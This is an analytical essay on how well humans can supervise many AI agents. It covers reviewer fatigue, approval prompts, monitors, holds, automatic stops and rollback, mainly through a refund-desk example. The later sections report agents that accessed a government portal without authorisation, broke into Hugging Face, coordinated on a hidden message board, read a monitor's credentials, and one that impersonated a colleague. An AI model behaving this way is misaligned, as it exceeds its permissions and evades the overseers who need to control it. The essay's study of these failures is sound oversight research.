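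Assuming the same reviewer accuracy for all cases is probably also too generous. Reviewers get the cases on which the agent was least confident, and these may be harder for people too. The paper acknowledges this and gives the break-even reviewer accuracy for each policy. Sonnet 5's policy meets the target if reviewers get at least 67.7% of their cases right, while GPT-5.4's needs 80.5%. A company could test its own reviewers on a few hundred such cases and compare their accuracy with the break-even figure before deployment.

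Chatrath and colleagues also tried a stricter definition of success, which excluded correct answers if the agent had made a serious procedural error. About 22% of all runs contained such an error. Under this definition, GPT-5.4 needed 46.9% review and Sonnet 5 needed 41.6%. The paper's text describes both systems as undeployable under this definition, but its table shows both meeting the target. The two Gemini Flash systems went from about 38% review to 100%. How much supervision an agent needs therefore depends on what the company counts as a failure, and the company has to decide that before it measures the other rates.

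## How reliable human reviewers are when failures are rare or alarms are many

The earlier formula for escaped failures assumed that anyone who opens a wrong case will notice the error. To drop that assumption, let *d* be the share of opened wrong cases that the reviewer recognises as wrong:

escaped failures = N × b × [1 − d × (r + (1 − r) × a)]

The inner bracket is the share of silent failures that a reviewer opens because the monitor flagged them or the audit picked them. In the example of 100 refunds with 12 silent failures, the monitor flags half of the failures and there is a 10% audit, so the share is 55%. A perfect reviewer would let 5.4 wrong refunds through. If the detection rate *d* is 70%, 7.4 get through, and if it is 14%, 11.1 of the 12 do. Experiments have found both detection rates, though not with refunds.

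### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) tested people on an artificial version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

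Later experiments found the effect with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more for untrained people when targets appear in at most 10% of images. Training doesn't remove the effect, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes in radiologists and airport security officers too. Radiologists look for very rare targets; North American breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

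The usual explanation is that people stop searching too early. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes a "quitting threshold", which drops when targets are rare, so people inspect less of the image before answering that nothing is there. In some experiments, people also got into the habit of pressing the "no" button. A reviewer who has approved the last sixty refunds could easily do the same, checking the amount but not the customer's name, then clicking "approve" out of habit.

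No participant in these experiments compared a payment with a returns policy, so the miss rates don't apply to refund review, but the mechanism probably does, at least in part. A refund reviewer, like a radiologist, looks at a case that stays on the screen and decides when to move on, whereas in older vigilance experiments the signal appeared briefly and vanished.

Agent failures may even be harder to find than a weapon in a suitcase, because the reviewer often doesn't know what to look for. Checking whether anything is wrong with a refund, for example, means searching for a very broad target. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything in a broad category. When the broad targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones.

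The prevalence effect is also an argument for management by exception, because a monitor that flags likely failures makes failures more common among the cases a person reviews. A reviewer who reads every case in a stream with 7% false successes sees a false success in about one case in fourteen. At the middle setting of Advani's classifier, half of the flagged cases were real failures.

Better agents undo some of this, because a smaller share of flags point to real failures. After the tenfold improvement in the earlier example, only 5 of 58 did. If reviewers miss 7% of flagged failures before the improvement and 30% after it, escaped failures fall from 23.5 per 1,000 tasks to 3.5, a sevenfold rather than tenfold improvement. These totals include both the monitor's misses and the reviewers'. The 30% figure is pessimistic because it comes from a still lower prevalence. Auditors of unflagged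 work have an even harder task, because only about 2 in 1,000 of their cases would contain a failure.

### Complacency and approval fatigue

Complacency is a different problem, in which people check an automated system less than they should because it usually works. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and concludes that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. A supervisor of forty agents always has other tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, argues that complacency can make highly reliable agents harder to oversee than unreliable ones, but it doesn't measure this effect.

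People develop alarm fatigue when most alarms are false. After dismissing hundreds, they stop taking the next one seriously. With AI agents, the alarm is often a request for permission, and the equivalent is approval fatigue.

The best measurement of human reviewers' reliability comes from the study in which Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers believed they were in a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

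The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%.

The participants were strangers working in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have harmed them, and a developer might read more carefully with a real project at stake. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default. But the gap between 14% and 89% is very large, and the decline within sessions is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

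Anthropic's data on real use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. They may be approving without reading, but most prompts are for harmless commands, so a careful reader might approve nearly as many. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people will scrutinise a few larger decisions, although they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

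Many users have stopped reading prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the two groups of users may explain part of the gap.

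### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users' oversight changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of its turns to about 9%.

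Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to actively monitoring and stepping in when something needs correcting. Dekker and Woods found effective supervisors doing much the same. If approvals catch only one dangerous command in seven, users may lose little protection by giving them up.

Alternatively, experienced users may check less and interrupt for reasons unrelated to vigilance. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing context or a correction, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user wanted to take the next step personally. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

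An interruption rate counts the times users stepped in but not the failures they missed, so it can't show how reliably they catch errors. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching nearly every serious error or hardly any. The data also describe people working closely with an agent, and a supervisor of forty refund agents can't work that closely with each one.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used software agents. Much of their oversight happened before the agent started, when they restricted what it could do or worked out a plan with it. They also watched runs and reviewed the results. Reviewing agent-written code was difficult, and some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as efficient rather than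 perfect oversight. Relying on tests in this way is risky, given how many wrong patches passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so other workplaces may differ.

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own routine work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group, and the result fell within the permitted range because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The scientists were specialists looking for faults in agents, but they first counted the run as a success and discovered the shortcut only when they went through the steps.

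### Twice the output, less review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines human review when the amount of work grows faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set out to use AI to double merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year, and it came close after ten months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

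Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. If the shares and the volume have roughly the same starting point, those 100 later became 310, of which 99 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

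The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the extra pull requests without it. A reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, but reviewers are unlikely to have found twice the time to do so.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that merged stayed flat, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Both could happen even if quality had fallen, because reviewers who approve without comment would also produce a high merge rate, and nobody reverts a change until someone notices the fault. He and colleagues say that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they treat the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.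 A refund desk that counted reversed payments would have the same problem, since fewer people looking for wrong refunds would also mean fewer reversals.

Other results from the same company suggest that reviewers hadn't given up. After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments on the work of four out of five coding agents than on human work, although agents' pull requests merged faster on average. But Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects. The rates were far lower for "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter with automated tools. These accounts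 are the closest example in these studies to one person running many agents.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as their load grows, sending them more cases could let more failures through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. It is not a human study. The model gives the chance that a reviewer correctly judges a dangerous action after *ℓ* earlier reviews as

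r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where *C* is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring and r_min is a floor of 20%. (This *r* is the reviewer's reliability, not the monitor's recall.) With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect up to 25 reviews, 60% reliable at 45, and from 65 onwards recognises only one dangerous action in five.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents. An automatic guard gave each action a risk score, allowed the low-scoring actions and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer.

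| Capacity C | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, sending everything to reviewers was worse than sending about two thirds. Turan says that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has yet fitted the curve to real people. The percentages mean little by themselves, since Turan chose difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous, a far higher share than there would be in ordinary work.

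The same curve can be applied to Advani's classifier. In this example, one supervisor has capacity for 36 reviews and receives all the flags from a day's 1,000 tasks, 70 of which are false successes.

| Flags | False successes among them | Recognised, cases in random order | Recognised, most suspicious cases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| 100 | 50 | 32 | 39 |
| 200 | 62 | 26 | 42 |

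When the supervisor reviews flags in random order, the more sensitive settings flag more failures, but the supervisor recognises fewer failures. If the supervisor starts with the most suspicious cases, the extra flags do no harm, because only the cases least likely to matter are left by the time the supervisor tires. The last column assumes that failures are evenly spread within each added batch of flags. A shop that can hold refunds until the evening can therefore avoid much of the problem by sorting the queue, but sorting isn't possible when the supervisor must answer each flag as it arrives.

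An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones that also need approval. When the guard sent 88% of harmless actions to review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack didn't work until there were about 100 harmless actions. At a refund desk, a fraudster could submit dozens of odd but legitimate requests before the fraudulent one.

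### Limiting the load

The obvious remedy is to cap the number of cases each person reviews. None of these studies tested a cap directly, but there is indirect evidence for one. The testers caught less as prompts accumulated, and reviewers' written comments didn't increase with their workload. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern them.

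A limit based on time alone, such as 36 ten-minute reviews a day, does not account for accuracy. Anthropic's figure of 50 prompts can't be used to set the limit either, because a permission prompt takes only seconds to answer. An organization has to measure how the share of failures its own reviewers catch changes over a shift, and stop them before that share drops too far.

The shop must also decide what happens to cases above the limit. If they simply go through, nobody reviews them even though they were flagged. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may pass without human review, and setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. The shop could also slow the agents down or pay for another reviewer.

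### Planting errors

A shop can measure how often reviewers miss wrong refunds by inserting some into the queue and counting how many they catch. If they catch 40 of 50, the estimate of *d* is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 67 to 89%. That is precise enough to tell a good reviewer from one who approves everything, but comparing catch rates at the start and end of a shift would take several times as many inserted refunds.

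The planted cases should resemble real failures, such as refunds that follow last month's policy and messages that claim success, because absurd errors would make the reviewers look better than they are. Approving a planted case should not move any money, which Anthropic ensured by changing only the text of the prompt. Planting errors also makes failures more common, so reviewers may do better during the test than they would without it. Adding five planted errors to the 58 flags in the earlier example nearly doubles the share of wrong cases, from 9% to 16%.

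That side effect could be useful, and psychologists have tried it as a treatment, with mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and proposes planted targets as a remedy. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one improved detection of rare targets. They inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also produced more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

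Double screening takes twice the reading time. If two reviewers each missed 30% of wrong refunds independently, only 9% would get past both. But reviewers are likely to overlook the same subtle errors, so the real figure would probably be higher. A shop could reserve double screening for large payments.

Rewards may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, although prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. Accountability also matters. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more. Planted errors give an organization a fair basis for rewarding reviewers and holding them accountable, provided that reviewers know about the planted errors and missing one doesn't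 count as misconduct.

### Making cases quicker to check

Having the reviewer read every message is not a solution. In an example from Passi and Singh, five agents assigned to find which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading. Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning that a supervisor should see the few signs that would reveal a failure in time to act.

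A biologist in their study had such a sign for a task about how flies walk. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines alternate when a fly is walking, so a glance at the plot would show if the agent had analysed the wrong data. But the plot would still look right if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame.

For a refund, the equivalent is a screen that shows the payment provider's record, the original order and the relevant policy clause side by side. The reviewer can then answer narrow questions, such as whether the amount paid equals the amount owed. The experiment with broad and specific targets suggests that narrow questions would reduce misses, though nobody has tested this on agent output. Something other than the agent should assemble the screen. Even a good checklist draws attention away from whatever it leaves out, so reviewers should still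 open some full records.

### Rotation

Rotation has the weakest evidence of these remedies. The testers' detection rate fell from 17% to 5% within a session, so a fresh reviewer would plausibly catch more, but Anthropic didn't test whether a break or a change of reviewer restores detection. An organization that plants errors for its reviewers to find could test this in a few weeks by comparing short shifts with long ones.

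Another reason to rotate people between reviewing refunds and handling them is that someone who has only ever approved an agent's refunds may not know the returns policy well enough to see that one is wrong. This is an inference from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite. In those experiments, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding faults in code.

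## Whether the supervisor can still act once an exception is found

A reviewer who reads a flagged refund carefully may see that the money went to the wrong person but be too late to get it back. The supervisor's options depend on how far the agents have got by then and on what would be lost by stopping them. Dekker and Woods's air traffic experiment is about the choice of whether to intervene.

### A failed radio under free-flight rules

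In the 1990s aviation planners proposed "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own course, altitude and speed, and controllers would step in only when the aircraft could not resolve a conflict or the airspace became too busy. No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods invented incidents that could happen in one and asked working professionals to solve them. Four controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, an airline dispatcher and a pilot studied mock pages from future handbooks, then gathered around a single radar picture.

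In the incident the paper describes in most detail, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft signals that its radio has failed. Its altitude reports have also stopped, just after it announced a climb. The aircraft is heading for its home base but might land at the nearest suitable airport instead.

One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming aircraft, which a colleague said would be "a mad scramble". The group then considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller could not listen to them all. Taking control of only the leading aircraft seemed risky because nobody knew what those behind would do. A general warning would have given pilots little information because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and the group never agreed on an option.

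Dekker and Woods conclude that the controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to control and how much authority to take from the pilots, and that these choices were linked. If they intervened early, they had to control many aircraft because nobody yet knew which ones the problem would affect, and controlling many aircraft slows traffic and overloads the controllers. Waiting let them control only a few, but they then had to take much of the pilots' authority, giving detailed instructions in very little time while other aircraft nearby still chose their own routes.

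They also doubt that controllers would learn from experience when to intervene. After a close call, controllers would probably start intervening earlier. But intervening early keeps them from seeing whether the problem would have developed, so they may gradually go back to waiting longer, until they have another close call.

A threshold alarm, such as one that sounds when two aircraft come within a set distance, doesn't solve this. If it is set to sound late, the controller takes over in the middle of a worsening situation, and if it is set to sound early, it comes too early to mean much. Either way, all the work passes from the machine to the person when the alarm sounds.

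Dekker and Woods recommend continuous signs of difficulty instead. The machine would show throughout how hard it is working to keep things on target, and why, so the supervisor could look into the problem before deciding whether to step in. They did not test this design. Language-model agents may not report their own difficulty reliably, since Kaddour and colleagues found agents' stated confidence a poor guide to failure. A measure from outside the agent would be safer. For example, a dashboard could display the CURA monitor's running total as it rises, as well as the final alarm.

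The experiment was exploratory, and its six participants worked from still pictures with no time limit because the researchers wanted them to consider as many possibilities as they could. It explains why experts disliked every option, but it can't show how often they would have acted too late. The claim that training cannot remove the dilemma is also argued rather than tested, since the participants were all new to the rules. Other incidents in the series, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, confirmed that the three choices depend on one another. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let anomalies escalate because they did not know how a manual correction would interact with the automatic one.

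The supervisor of a refund desk has the same three choices. If the monitor flags three refunds with the same wrong fee, the supervisor must decide whether to act now or wait for a fourth, whether to pause one agent or all forty, and whether to require approval for payments or take over the cases entirely. Unlike an aircraft in mid-air, a refund agent can usually stop. A needless pause only makes some customers wait, so the supervisor can act early and broadly much more often than a controller can.

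### How much happens before anyone knows

The number of actions that agents take between the start of a fault and its discovery is their exposure:

exposure = agents × actions per hour × hours until detection

Suppose the shop installs a new prompt at nine in the morning, and it leads all forty agents to misread one clause of the returns policy. The supervisor finds out at three in the afternoon. For each of its ten refunds an hour, an agent updates the order record, pays the customer and sends an email, which makes 30 actions an hour:

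40 × 30 × 6 = 7,200 actions

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, messages, and deleting or overwriting data as examples of irreversible actions. A shop can make deletions and overwrites reversible by keeping the old version of every record. The table assumes that the shop does this and that the misread clause applies to one refund in twenty.

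| Action | Exposure | Wrong actions | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the order record | 2,400 | 120 | Restore the old values with a script |
| Pay the customer | 2,400 | 120 | Ask for overpayments back and pay any shortfall |
| Send an email | 2,400 | 120 | Send a correction |

In this example, exposure is therefore much larger than the harm. But if nobody can tell which refunds the clause affected, someone has to check all 2,400, which takes 120 hours at three minutes each. An action can also become irreversible over time. Restoring an order record does little good once the warehouse has shipped a replacement based on the altered record.

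The clock should run until the agents stop, which may be well after the monitor raises a flag. If a busy supervisor takes 90 minutes to get to the flag, the agents complete another 600 refunds.

### Staging, holds, automatic stops and rollback

Each of these measures changes a different part of the calculation. The last column shows how many payments have left the shop by the time the agents stop.

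| Measure | What it changes | Payments sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,400 |
| Staging: four agents get the new prompt first | Number of agents | 240 |
| Hold: payments wait four hours | Time in which payments can take effect | 800 |
| Automatic stop after six minutes | Hours until the agents stop | 40 |
| Rollback | How many actions the shop can undo afterwards | 2,400 |

**Staging** means trying a change on a few agents before the rest get it. It catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If the new prompt spoiled only one refund in 1,000, there would be a 79% chance that none of the 240 staged refunds showed the problem. Staging also can't help with a change that reaches every agent at once, such as a payment provider altering its error messages.

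**Holding** an action gives the supervisor time to cancel it. The exposure for held actions is

agents × actions per hour × (hours until detection − hours held)

or zero if the hold is longer than the time to detection. In the example, a hold of six hours or more would stop every wrong payment. The emails have to wait as well, or customers will hear about money that the shop then cancels. The agents must also have no way to release a payment themselves. The obvious cost is that customers get their money later, so a shop might hold only the larger refunds.

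**An automatic stop** pauses an agent or the whole fleet when a check fails, without waiting for a person. Like other threshold alarms, it can come too early or too late. Early stops are tolerable if restarting is easy, but a badly timed stop can cause new errors. For example, an agent stopped after paying a customer but before recording the payment may pay again when it restarts. A warning also has to come before the damage. In the failures CURA caught, it gave a median warning of 31 steps, which would help only if the payment fell within those steps.

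**Rollback** returns a system to an earlier state. It is least useful for anything already sent outside the system, and it can make matters worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that a restored agent can repeat payments it has already made. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a key, so the receiving system can recognise duplicates. A language model writes its request afresh each time, so the repeated request may differ from the original and produce a different key.

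They also examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions, to find where the errors began and what could have corrected them. In 35 runs, restoring the agent's own state to a point just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Going back far enough is also difficult, because the typical error arose 18% of the way through a run and the symptom appeared much later. In 31% of the runs something flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty state. These figures are estimates, because a language model made the judgements by reading the records and nobody restored the agents to see what would happen.

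Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

None of the four measures can make people forget what they have read. If an agent emails one customer's address to another, the shop can delete its own copy of the message and correct its records, but the recipient still has the address.

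### Twelve weeks to report one agent

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It had been researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

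Nobody appears to have noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by August 12, almost eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the agency that runs the portal, in a September 10 email to an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

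OpenAI therefore noticed the access first, but through something closer to a late audit than an exception signal. The government's own systems had missed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. The agency could not repair the weakness until it knew about it, so its time to detection was about twelve weeks, not eight. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A refund desk can avoid part of this delay by deciding in advance who will contact the payment provider or the affected customers, and through which channel.

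Looking for old failures is expensive too. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity costs more than $500,000 a day. The review covers 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations so far.

### The victim noticed first

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Between July 11 and 13, agents in these tests broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion, and had already begun containing the damage when OpenAI's teams got in touch.

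Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems started a separate investigation. OpenAI did not connect the two incidents until July 20, when it realised that the attacker was probably its own agents.

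OpenAI had seen warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents in a security test but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI paused the tests in early July after an outage, then resumed them on July 7. The leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

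The monitor had flagged an exception two weeks before the attack, and people had looked at it and let the agents continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The decision resembles the early half of Dekker and Woods's dilemma, when the evidence seems too weak to justify interrupting. Pausing a test, however, must be far easier than clearing airspace.

Stopping the agents also took longer than finding them. OpenAI began halting the tests as soon as it had investigated the July 19 alert. It reported that by July 23 it had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack. It stopped training and running the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down another version it had since found. A company can't pause its whole fleet quickly unless it knows everything that is running.

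Most of this chronology is OpenAI's own account. METR investigated the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises but did not examine how the company detected or responded to the incident.

### When many agents fail together

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had intended all the agents on the board to work in isolation. More than 50 had joined it within a few hours of its first message. The counts are approximate because some activity was missing from the data and METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the rest.

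*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. METR found that many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Because the agents had similar training and faced similar obstacles, they tended to look for the same way around them, and their messages spread one agent's discovery to hundreds of others.

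Refund agents can fail together even if they never communicate. If they share a model, they may all misread the same sentence. A bad instruction in a shared prompt reaches every case, and a wrong price in a shared product table causes an error in every refund for that product.

An average failure rate doesn't show this. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, and the monitor flags every one of them. If failures are independent, the fleet's 400 refunds an hour produce about four flags, and more than ten in only about 0.3% of hours. Now suppose a shared fault spoils every refund in one hour out of 100, and nothing goes wrong in the other 99. The average is still 1%, but the supervisor gets no flags for days and then 400 at once, which is about 67 hours of work at ten minutes each.

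Reserve staff can handle only a small burst of flags. Clearing 50 flags within an hour takes nine people, and clearing 400 takes 67, so a team that normally needs one reviewer will not keep enough others on call. It needs to be able to pause all its agents instead. The supervisor can then read a few flagged cases, look for what they have in common, and correct the cause once. A shared fault is often quicker to diagnose than 400 separate ones, as long as the agents aren't producing more flagged cases in the meantime.

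A simple count can trigger the pause. If the monitor normally flags one refund in twenty, the supervisor gets about 20 flags an hour. If the flags are independent, 40 or more in an hour would occur by chance less than once in 18,000 hours. A rule that pauses all forty agents at 40 flags in an hour would therefore almost never trigger by accident, and it would work even if the supervisor was away.

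The pause has to cover payments already waiting to go out and any agents the refund agents have started. The agents must also be unable to access the pause control. Axios reports that during the July incident, agents inside OpenAI's systems could read credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. The person on duty needs permission to use the pause without first asking a manager, since another 67 refunds go out during every ten minutes of discussion.

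The fleet needs spare capacity to catch up after a pause. If 300 refund requests arrive each hour and the agents can handle 400, a two-hour pause leaves a backlog of 600 that takes six hours to clear. A fleet that already runs at full capacity never catches up, which gives its supervisor a strong reason not to pause it.

Running half the agents on a different model would limit some shared faults, but not those from the prompt or the data. The shop would also have to audit each model separately.

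The count rule fails if the monitor makes the same mistake as the agents, because the number of flags then stays normal. Random audits can still find the fault, though slowly. If the misread clause makes one refund in twenty wrong and the shop audits 20 unflagged cases a day, the chance of finding at least one wrong refund on the first day is 64%. By the end of that eight-hour day, the agents will have made about 160 wrong refunds.
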